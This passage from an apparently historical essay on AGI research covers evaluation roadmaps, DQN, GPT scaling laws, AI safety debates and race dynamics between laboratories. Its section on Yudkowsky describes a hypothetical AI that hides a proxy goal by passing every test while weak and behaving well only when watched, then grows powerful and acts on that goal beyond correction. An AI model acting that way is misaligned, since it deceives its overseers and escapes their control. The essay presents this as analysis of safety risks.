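Researchers in the AGI community knew they had this problem. Several workshops on evaluation in 2008 and 2009 led to a roadmap by twelve researchers, including Goertzel, in AAAI's magazine, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The roadmap runs from a newborn child to an adult, with seven test scenarios along the way. In one, a system would have to learn video games its builders had never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controls. The researchers warned that even Pong, one of the first video games, might be too hard to start with. Other scenarios included preschool, a school reading course and making coffee in a stranger's house.

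The tasks were often well chosen. In one, Sam watches Ben put a red ball in a red box and then leaves the room. Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the machine has to identify where Sam thinks the ball is. To answer "the red box", it must distinguish Sam's belief from the ball's actual location, as most children can by about age five.

However, Adams and colleagues admitted that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was "practically impossible" because human abilities are so varied. They also disagreed about which abilities a machine should acquire first. Supporters of deep learning wanted to start with perception and movement, while supporters of logic preferred language and reasoning. A system that couldn't recognise a cup might therefore be failing, or its designers might have planned to add perception later.

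The researchers suggested that a system doing well on half of the listed areas of ability would have made very substantial progress, and that one doing well on 90% would be almost there. This is doubtful, because the remaining areas could be much harder, and the roadmap itself quotes a warning that a design that meets some of the requirements may not extend to the rest. The researchers also recognised that someone could pass a long list of tests with a separate specialised program for each, which is also a weakness of Nilsson's employment test.

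Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, attributed the difficulty to cognitive synergy. If general intelligence appears only when all the parts work together, a system with most of the parts may do little, and a simple specialised program will beat it on almost any particular test. This could well be true, but researchers with a hopeless design could give the same explanation for their poor results.

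The feasibility objection is that nobody can tell whether a direct attempt to build AGI is progressing slowly or failing. Suppose a funder thinks a design has a 10% chance of being sound. If sound and unsound designs would both produce nothing useful for ten years, the funder should still think 10% after ten years without results. Now suppose the design can be put through a series of independent tests, each of which a sound design passes 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Three passes would raise the chance to about 88%, while a failure on the first test would cut it to under 3%. The funder could use either result to decide whether to continue.

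Goertzel compared Webmind to a rocket that needed only its nosecone when the investors lost patience. But rocket engineers can measure an engine's thrust on a test stand long before the rocket is complete, and Webmind had no similar test. Goertzel had written that an IQ test for it would have to wait until there were many intelligent programs of the same type. A sensible funder could therefore refuse to pay for the project, even if general AI was possible and his design was right.

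### Yudkowsky changes his mind

The most influential safety objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who had once wanted general AI as soon as possible. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" here means the point at which machines more intelligent than people start to transform the world too fast for anyone to predict. Yudkowsky and Goertzel belonged to the same circle. Goertzel advertised his gene-data firm on a mailing list that Yudkowsky had started, and later served as the institute's director of research.

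Yudkowsky at first argued for building superhuman AI quickly. About 150,000 people die every day, so if such a machine could end death, each year of delay would mean about 55 million more deaths. He also feared that nanotechnology might destroy civilisation first. He wasn't much worried about what goals the machine would have, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to work out what was right and do it.

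He gave up this last assumption in stages. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he argued that designers had to give a machine good goals deliberately, though he still hoped to build one soon. In essays from autumn 2008, he described his earlier confidence as a mistake that could have killed everyone if he had been a more capable programmer. He made his fullest argument the same year in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book about global catastrophes.

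Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are separate. A chess program does not start caring about its opponent's feelings as it gets better at chess, and he saw no reason why a more general program would. He then discussed a proposal to train machines to make people happy, using smiles and other expressions to measure success. While such a machine is weak, its best way to get smiles is to please people, so it will pass every test. Once it is powerful enough, it might get more smiles by covering the planet with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Its goal would have been the same all along, but its builders would not have seen that the goal was smiles rather than happiness.

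Yudkowsky added that a machine able to improve its own design might become much more powerful so quickly that no one would have time to correct its goals. He concluded that researchers must solve the problem of goals before anyone builds general AI. Goertzel planned to let Webmind rewrite its own code, which was the kind of step Yudkowsky had come to fear.

The empirical weakness of this case is that nobody in 2008 had a system remotely capable of behaving this way, and how quickly a machine could improve itself was a guess. The point about testing is stronger because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. A system that behaves well only while its developers are watching would pass any test they observe.

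### Which technology should come first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trying to ban a dangerous technology forever will probably fail if it is useful and many countries can develop it. But he thought governments and researchers may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, a principle he called differential technological development.

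Suppose general AI is 20 years away and a reliable method for giving it good goals is 30 years away. Then for ten years people will be able to build general AI but not make it safe. A discovery that brings both forward by five years leaves that gap unchanged, while one that brings only the method forward by ten years closes it. So the principle is a test for individual projects, based on which of the two dates each brings closer, and not a case for or against all AI research.

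Gubrud had also worried about the order in which technologies would arrive. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that it would be better for superintelligent machines to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because they could help people control nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make the machines safe. He therefore did not simply recommend delaying AI. The difficulty is that the same research can bring forward both the machines and the means of making them safe. For example, a better understanding of how a program represents its goals would help people make it safe, but would also help them make it work.

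### The AAAI panel

Mainstream researchers examined these fears in 2008 and 2009, when AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel to study AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI asked the panel to consider, among other things, whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel had 25 members, including Ng and Mitchell but not Goertzel, Legg, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Many of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

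That August, the chairs reported that the panel was generally sceptical about runaway self-improvement, usually called an "intelligence explosion", and about a large-scale loss of control. The panel still recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". The panel also suggested explaining to the public why AI scientists were not worried.

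The recommendation about verification was useful whether or not the fears were justified. The reassurance was less convincing because it seems to have depended largely on how far the field was from general intelligence. Machines that cannot find their way around an office will not take over the world, but their limits are little evidence that more capable machines would be safe. As long as most researchers thought AGI was infeasible, they had little reason to ask whether it would be safe.

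### Whether early systems can teach safety

Goertzel thought general AI was feasible, so he needed a different answer. In October 2010 he published a long reply to his colleagues at the institute, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that AGI carried serious risks, but not that building it without a proof of safety would almost certainly end the human race. He complained that nobody had set out the argument for that claim carefully enough to check. Even if most possible minds would be hostile or indifferent to people, he wrote, engineers do not pick a mind at random, and they can design it to resemble human minds in important ways and teach it.

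His main proposal was to learn about safety by building early AGI systems and studying them, because a theory of machine ethics developed before such systems existed would probably be about the wrong kind of machine. This worry was reasonable, since the Dartmouth founders had tried to describe intelligence from first principles and had been wrong about most of what would be difficult. In 2014 Yudkowsky's institute was still publishing lists of unsolved problems and had no method that anyone could apply to a working system.

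The disagreement is about whether an early system's behaviour reliably predicts a later one's. If abilities grow gradually and a machine with a child's intelligence has much the same faults as one with an adult's, researchers can find and correct the faults while they are harmless. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces describes a fault that stays hidden until the machine is powerful.

Goertzel's proposal is riskier if he is right about cognitive synergy. If the parts of a general intelligence achieve little until they all work together, its builders might see a weak system for years and then a very capable one soon after fixing the last component. They would need to know roughly how close they were to decide when to stop experimenting freely and start taking precautions. According to the roadmap he had helped write, nobody had a precise way to measure that.

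## 2010–2022: DeepMind, OpenAI and whether general AI needed a deliberate attempt

Before 2010 there was little evidence for or against the causal claim that general AI will arise only if someone aims at it. Webmind and OpenCog had tried to build general AI and fallen far short, but narrow work had produced nothing general either. By 2022 a single language model could translate, answer questions, write programs and attempt tasks its makers had never considered. Such models were not AGI, but they were much more general than any earlier system, so it matters to the causal claim who built them, what the builders wanted and what they borrowed from others.

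### A business plan for AGI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game developer before he turned to neuroscience, and Legg had worked with Hutter on universal intelligence. In a Stanford interview that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that investors "were quite confused" by the founders' plan to solve intelligence first and then "use it to solve everything else". By solving intelligence, they meant building AGI.

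In *DeepMind* (2022), the company's podcast, Legg said that ten or twelve years earlier AGI had been "lunatic fringe", and that other researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. Some of them later applied to DeepMind for jobs. An article on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' website describes Hassabis hesitating mid-sentence before saying "AGI" in a talk in August 2010. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), even his own professors had doubts, especially about doing the work in a company instead of a university.

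Successful founders tend to enjoy remembering the people who doubted them, so these stories are weaker evidence than DeepMind's funding. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article, reports that the company raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. The year before, Thiel had said his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive. So 70% of the money came from someone who already believed in the aim, and it is hard to see who else would have invested. This supports the causal claim, at least for DeepMind's first years. But the reluctance did not last long, since Google bought the company for $600 million in January 2014.

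### How the Atari agent learned

DeepMind started with the video games of the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Games have clear scores, and a program can play them any number of times. The first was Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth. The program lost every game 21–0 for what felt to Hassabis like six months, though he says it may have been two. He wondered whether DeepMind was ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning games.

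*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), described a program that played seven Atari games. Two years later, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported a larger test on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*. They called the program a deep Q-network, or DQN.

DQN received the picture on the screen, the score and, in some games, the number of lives left. It also had a list of the possible joystick actions, but no information about what they did. It shrank each picture to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and passed the last four to a neural network, so that the network could detect movement. For each action, the network produced a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward if the program took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Each decision of delay reduced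 a reward's value by 1%, so a point 100 decisions away, or about seven seconds of play, was worth 0.99^100, or roughly 0.37, of a point now.

At first the Q-values were meaningless. The program improved them with a rule from Q-learning, a method that was already more than twenty years old:

Q(s, a) = r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is an action, r is its immediate reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the Q-value of the best action, a′, in that new situation. Suppose the ball in Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, is falling towards the left. The network gives "move left" a value of 0.50. The program moves left and scores nothing, but it can now reach the ball, and the best action in the new situation has a value of 0.80. The rule gives 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79, so training raises the network's estimate for "move left"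 from 0.50 towards 0.79. Over millions of such corrections, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

Earlier researchers had found that this procedure could go badly wrong with a neural network, because each correction also changes the estimates that the next corrections rely on. A program that has just learned to move left will also see mostly the left side of the screen, and may forget what to do on the right. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million frames and trained the network on random samples from them, which mixed old situations with new ones. In the 2015 version they also calculated the right-hand side of the rule with an older copy of the network, which they replaced occasionally. To make the program explore, they had it choose every action at random at first, then gradually reduced the share of random actions to one in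 ten.

### What was general about it

The 2013 version beat a human expert at three of its seven games. In Breakout it averaged 168 points against the expert's 31, but in Seaquest it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010. In the larger test, DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score, on a scale where random play counts as 0%, and Mnih and colleagues counted this as human level. This measure covered final skill but not learning speed. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played for the equivalent of 38 days.

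It did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer has to cross a room full of ladders and hazards before scoring any points. A program that starts by pressing buttons at random will almost never get that far, so it has no reward to learn from.

The team used the same learning algorithm, network design and settings for all 49 games. They had chosen the settings by informal trials on only five of the games, so the results on the other 44 are good evidence that the method was general. But they trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on one game could not play another well. The general method thus produced 49 narrow programs. Nilsson had asked for an educable system that would build each new skill on the last, but learning Pong did not help DQN learn Breakout.

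DeepMind itself described DQN more ambitiously. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called it the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could learn a wide variety of tasks from raw pixels. They imagined people asking the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. DQN could not do this, because a trip has no running score to learn from and nobody can repeat one a million times.

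Much of DQN came from work on narrower problems. Gerald Tesauro had built a backgammon program that reached a superhuman level by playing itself, and the idea of storing experiences came from a 1993 report on robots. Researchers had developed DQN's type of network for recognising images. The 2013 version cropped the screen to a square because it reused graphics-chip code from the winning program in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and that code needed square images. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Liang, Machado and colleagues showed that much simpler programs could compete with DQN if people built some of the same assumptions about images into them.

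Still, most of the field had given up on combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. When others tried Tesauro's approach on chess and Go, it did less well, and many concluded that it worked only for backgammon. Most researchers moved to simpler mathematical methods that were less likely to go wrong. Hassabis says that almost nobody had used reinforcement learning on anything larger than toy problems. DeepMind wanted one method that would work on everything, which gave it a reason to persist through months of losing at Pong. A company that only wanted a program that played Pong well would have written one in an afternoon. However, Mnih and colleagues also report that interest in the combination was already reviving, so others might have succeeded within a few years.

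DeepMind's next successes were also at games. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the following year AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. By 2020 DeepMind had an agent that succeeded at all 57 games in the standard Atari set. But the systems that became general enough for everyday work came from a different line of research.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

OpenAI's founders set it up in San Francisco in 2015, partly because they worried about who would build AGI first. It tried several approaches before concentrating on language models. A language model estimates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. After "She spread butter on the", it might give "toast" a probability of 40%, "bread" 30% and "ceiling" almost nothing. Training compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the text and adjusts the network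 to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text already contains the answers.

Predicting the next word well takes many different abilities, though the task sounds narrow. A model needs a fact to continue "The capital of Peru is", arithmetic to continue "17 + 25 =", and both languages to continue a French translation of an English sentence. A model that gets better at this one task may therefore get better at many others.

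The first GPT, in 2018, had 12 layers and about 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. After it learned from a large body of text, researchers had to retrain it for each task, usually with thousands of examples. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits it with showing that one model could handle multiple tasks without retraining. GPT-2 did many of them badly, and correctly answered only 4% of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

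Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They tested whether it could learn a task from examples in its input. A user might type three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, and the model would continue the pattern. Nothing in the network changes, so the same model can translate for one user and correct grammar for the next. Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 examples, which they called few-shot learning. They also tested it with only an instruction, which they called zero-shot. These are some of the results:

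| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| HellaSwag (most sensible ending) | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-3 scored lower than the earlier systems on two of these four tests, and its HellaSwag score was below the human score of about 96%. But the earlier systems in the three lower rows had been trained specifically for their tests, and the ones for TriviaQA and Natural Questions could also look up information. GPT-3 was competitive with these specialized systems after seeing at most a few dozen examples, whereas MYCIN's builders would have needed months of interviews to cover a new subject.

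The LAMBADA test asks a language model to supply the final word of a passage. Nothing in the prompt indicates that the passage ends there, so the model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Examples with a single word filled in at the end make the format clear. They raised GPT-3's accuracy by about ten percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost twenty. The ability to learn from examples therefore appeared with size, without anyone having programmed it.

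The experiment was flawed because a programming error left some test questions in the web pages used to train GPT-3. Retraining would have cost too much, so the team compared the scores with and without the affected questions and found that most hardly changed. The LAMBADA result is probably sound.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop soon afterwards found it remarkable that these abilities came just from a larger model and more data. GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2.

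### The scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a larger model would be better. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. If a model gives that word a probability of 50%, its loss on the word is 0.7, and if it gives 5%, the loss is 3.0.

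With enough data and training, loss followed a simple rule, in which N is the number of parameters:

L is proportional to N^(−0.076)

If the number of parameters, N, grows tenfold, the loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, so it falls by about 16%. A model with a loss of 3.0 would drop to 2.52, and the probability it typically gives the right word would rise from 5% to about 8%. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so by this rule, its loss should be about 30% lower. To halve the loss, a developer would need roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

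These are poor returns by most standards, but they were predictable. Kaplan and colleagues also found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 altered the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore train a series of cheap models, draw a line through their results and estimate how a very expensive one would do. People who paid for GPT-3 could check whether the smaller models were on the line, a test Webmind's investors had not had.

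The law is a limited guide to general intelligence. It predicts average loss, not which tasks a model will be able to do, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must flatten out eventually. They also made an important mistake in advising developers with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

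The error came from the schedule for adjusting the network during training. Developers usually make the adjustments smaller as training goes on, and the schedule should end when the training does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run. Halfway through a long run, the adjustments are still too large for the best result, so training on less text looked worse than it should have, which distorted the comparison between data and size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used about the same amount of computing but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. OpenAI had been right that scale would work, but by this standard GPT-3 was much too large for its training text, with fewer than two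 tokens per parameter against Chinchilla's twenty.

### The Bitter Lesson and the bet on scale

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made a historical argument for scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He wrote that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes it. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where search or learning on faster machines eventually beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. He called the lesson bitter because it meant that much careful work had been irrelevant.

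If Sutton is right, Feigenbaum's knowledge principle was good advice in the 1970s but bad advice for the long run. Capable programs would still need a great deal of knowledge, but people should not put it in by hand. Sutton's short essay does not consider cases where more computing did not help, such as the General Problem Solver, which gained little from faster hardware. The essay also supports the direct pursuit of general AI less clearly than it may seem to. Sutton recommends general methods, but all four of his examples are narrow tasks, and somebody who cared only about speech recognition could have learned the same lesson.

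Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who uses a pseudonym, came closer to the causal claim in a 2020 essay, "The Scaling Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a large enough network, trained on enough data with a simple goal such as predicting text, will develop general abilities without further breakthroughs in design. Branwen argued that few organisations believed this strongly enough to spend money on it. DeepMind had more money than OpenAI but expected to have to work out the brain's mechanisms one at a time, and Google's other main AI group, Google Brain, preferred projects with practical uses. Dozens of companies could have afforded to train GPT-3, which probably cost several million dollars.

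There is good evidence that many experts did not expect scale to work. In *Frontier AI*, the investor Matt Turck (2018) wrote that people in the field were wondering whether deep learning had reached diminishing returns. He recounted that Geoffrey Hinton had questioned backpropagation, which Hinton had helped to invent, and suggested starting again. Early in 2020 other researchers noted that doubling model size had just improved results on the LAMBADA test by only 1.5%, and wrote that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted them in the GPT-3 paper, directly before reporting that GPT-3 had gained 8 points on the same test without any examples and 18 points with several.

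There were still doubts in May 2022, when DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could do about 600 tasks, such as playing games, labelling images and controlling a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, declared that scale was the only remaining problem. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) replied that Gato was generally worse than systems built for one purpose, and asked how much more text a model would need to learn that people do not normally sell their children. He thought developers would do better to start with a general model and train it further for particular jobs. This was sensible commercial advice, but his example is now dated, because later models rarely make such mistakes.

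This evidence supports the claim that building GPT-3 in 2020 required an unusual commitment to generality. It is weaker evidence that nobody else would have built such a model later, because people who wrongly expect an experiment to fail can change their minds when it becomes cheaper to run.

### What came from narrow work

Others invented most of what OpenAI used. The ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs, revived neural networks in 2012. Hardly anyone entered it in order to build AGI. The winning team trained its network on two graphics chips in five or six days.

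The transformer, which every GPT model uses, came from research on machine translation. Older translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose information about the beginning by the end. Around 2014 researchers added a mechanism called attention, which lets a network give more weight to the words that matter most at each step. To translate "bank" in "She sat on the bank of the river", for example, it should give a lot of weight to "river". *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports that one form of attention raised a system's English–German score by 2.8 points on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

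Two years later a team at Google dropped word-by-word reading and relied on attention alone. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), their transformer beat every earlier English–German system by more than two BLEU points after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. The transformer handles all the words of a text at once during training, so it suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, which later made very large models practical. The team had set out to improve translation, and OpenAI adopted its published design the following year.

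Other groups besides OpenAI also contributed to the steps that followed. Brown and colleagues credit three groups, including OpenAI and Google, with showing in 2018 that researchers could train a network on ordinary text and then adapt the whole network to a task. Google's model, BERT, set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" of ever larger language models. The scaling law had a forerunner too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu. The paper's title already described the scaling of deep learning as predictable.

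Google had an 11-billion-parameter model, T5, before GPT-3 came out, and it went on to build models comparable to GPT-3. By early 2022 it had described LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, and two models with over a trillion, which used only a fraction of their parameters for any one word. Microsoft, which supplied the computers for GPT-3, had its own 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020 and later built a 530-billion-parameter model with the chip maker Nvidia.

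These companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want breadth. Brown and colleagues point out that the older approach needed a new set of labelled examples for every task, which is expensive when there are many tasks. A general model, like Nilsson's educable system, is worth its cost only to a buyer with many jobs to automate, and there were hardly any such buyers in 2005. By 2018 Google needed software for search, translation, e-mail, advertising and much else, in dozens of languages, so it could justify a general language model without caring about AGI.

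People could also supply the main ideas without expecting AGI soon. Legg had long put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He told TIME that the deep learning pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had thought he was "pretty crazy" for this forecast until they changed their minds in 2023.

### The boat and the self-driving car

The AI researcher Katja Grace had predicted roughly this in 2014, in an online reading group she ran on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. When the group reached the passage in which Nilsson complains about respectability, she replied that work on weak AI would probably produce strong AI anyway, and would not take much longer than a deliberate attempt (Grace, 2014, *Superintelligence reading group*).

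Another participant objected that narrow programs, such as those that play chess, yield few general ideas. A self-driving car can find many routes between two places, the participant argued, but it won't start building a boat if its owner tells it to drive from California to Japan. Grace answered that people who kept improving the car would get closer to one that did. The car might first learn to check for a ferry, and a later version might find a supplier and buy a boat if there was no ferry. If the supplier was also automated, and the two systems communicated closely, the result would not be very different from a car that could make a boat.

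This forecast has not held up well for cars. Self-driving cars became much better at driving but did not start being used for other work, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still put Waymo's at level 2 of their scale in 2025. The objector was right that improving a product for one purpose mostly makes it better at that purpose.

It did much better as a forecast about research. No translation program grew into a general system by handling more exceptions. But narrow work on translation produced the transformer, which turned out to work for almost any kind of text, and later for pictures and sound, so other people could use it to pursue a broader goal. Grace's argument therefore needs one more step, in which someone notices that a method is more general than the problem it came from and wants to try it elsewhere. That takes some curiosity and a budget, but not necessarily a plan to build AGI.

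### How much difference the attempts made

This history contradicts the strong version of the causal claim, that there would have been no general-purpose models without a deliberate attempt at AGI. The main components came from people working on images, games and translation, and several rich companies had both the means and a commercial motive to combine them. Aiming at general intelligence was also not enough to find the right route. Goertzel spent two decades on designs that did not work, and DeepMind, which had far more money than OpenAI, put most of its effort into games.

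The weaker reading, that deliberate attempts brought the result forward, looks right, but it is hard to estimate by how much. One rough estimate uses the largest models published by companies other than OpenAI. Google's BERT had about 300 million parameters in October 2018, and Microsoft's largest model had 17 billion in February 2020. That is a 57-fold increase in sixteen months, or a doubling about every twelve weeks. At that rate, one of these companies would have matched GPT-3's 175 billion parameters around the end of 2020, only half a year after GPT-3 appeared.

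A delay of half a year is probably too short. Such trends tend to slow down because costs rise with every doubling, and part of this one was a response to OpenAI's own GPT-2. In Hoffmann and colleagues' list of the largest models of the period, the ones from other developers that matched GPT-3's size date from 2021 and 2022. Those developers already knew that the method worked, and would presumably have taken longer without that knowledge. Somebody would also have had to test a large model on tasks it had not trained for. Google had trained T5 separately for each test, which helps a model score well on benchmarks but is unlikely to reveal that it can learn from a few examples. A delay of one to four years seems a reasonable guess, though a longer one is possible if a laboratory had tried a large model, been disappointed and given up.

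This applies only to general-purpose models, and the systems of 2022 were still well short of AGI. Getting from those systems to AGI may need a deliberate attempt, even though the progress up to that point did not. Later progress cannot easily settle this, because after GPT-3 most of the organisations able to train the largest models adopted AGI as a goal. There is no longer a well-funded group of developers indifferent to general intelligence whose results could show how far narrow work would have gone.

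## 2015–2026: the argument that someone else will build it, and the calls to slow down

In 2000 an enthusiast for general AI could argue that nobody would build it unless a few people made a deliberate attempt. The founders of later laboratories expected somebody to build it whatever they did. They wanted the first builder to be someone careful, so they saw the danger of AGI as a reason to take part.

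### OpenAI's emails and Charter

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, e-mailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, which openly aimed at AGI, sixteen months earlier. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. The e-mail became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

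OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, turned this argument into policy. It said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

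The promise shows that OpenAI's leaders saw the danger of a race, but it leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals deserve help. Its founders did not fully trust even one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's proposed terms could give him that kind of power. Distrust of others who might build AGI helped create several of the companies now trying to build it. Musk left and later started xAI. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

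### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's founders had a fuller theory of how one careful company could make the others safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also argued since 2023 that some safety problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need such systems to study them. Goertzel had defended early AGI experiments in much the same way.

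Amodei admits to a tension in this plan, because leading gives a company more influence over the rest but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to run both races, and that this is a poor bargain if even the most careful company's standards are far too low.

Even if somebody will build AGI anyway, the argument for taking part holds only if a new laboratory does not bring the date forward by much or make its rivals less careful. OpenAI's GPT-3 probably brought general-purpose models forward by a year or more, which counts against the first condition.

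### One formula for both arguments

Whether somebody will build a thing depends on how many groups could try. Suppose N groups decide independently, and each goes ahead with probability p. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 200 groups could attempt general AI and each has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An attempt can therefore be likely even when each group is very unlikely to make one.

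General work will probably go undone if each group is very unlikely to try it. At 0.01% per group, the chance that any of the 200 tries is only 2%. It may also go undone if the groups' choices are correlated. If all 200 depend on one funder, and that funder has a 1% chance of approving such work, the chance is 1% instead of the 87% for independent choices. American AI in the early 1970s was closer to this case, because so much of its money came from DARPA. By the late 1990s, Webmind could raise money from private investors who did not care what DARPA wanted.

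The same formula shows why having many laboratories can be dangerous even if each is careful. Suppose a project would do great harm, and each of ten laboratories independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). All ten may mean well, but the most optimistic laboratory in effect decides for everybody, and its judgment is the most likely to be too optimistic.

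Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by pooling their evidence or accepting a majority vote. If six of the ten laboratories had to agree, the chance of going ahead by mistake would fall from 40% to about three in a million. That figure assumes that the laboratories make errors independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong 5% of the time, and a vote would not help.

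Deferring to the majority also has a drawback. DeepMind's founders would have had to defer to the many colleagues who dismissed AGI in 2010. But those colleagues mostly thought the project would fail, and a failed project wastes little besides investors' money. The case for deference is much stronger when others fear that a project will succeed and hurt people who never agreed to it.

### The race model

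The unilateralist's curse can occur without rivalry between the laboratories. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled rivalry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner chooses a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

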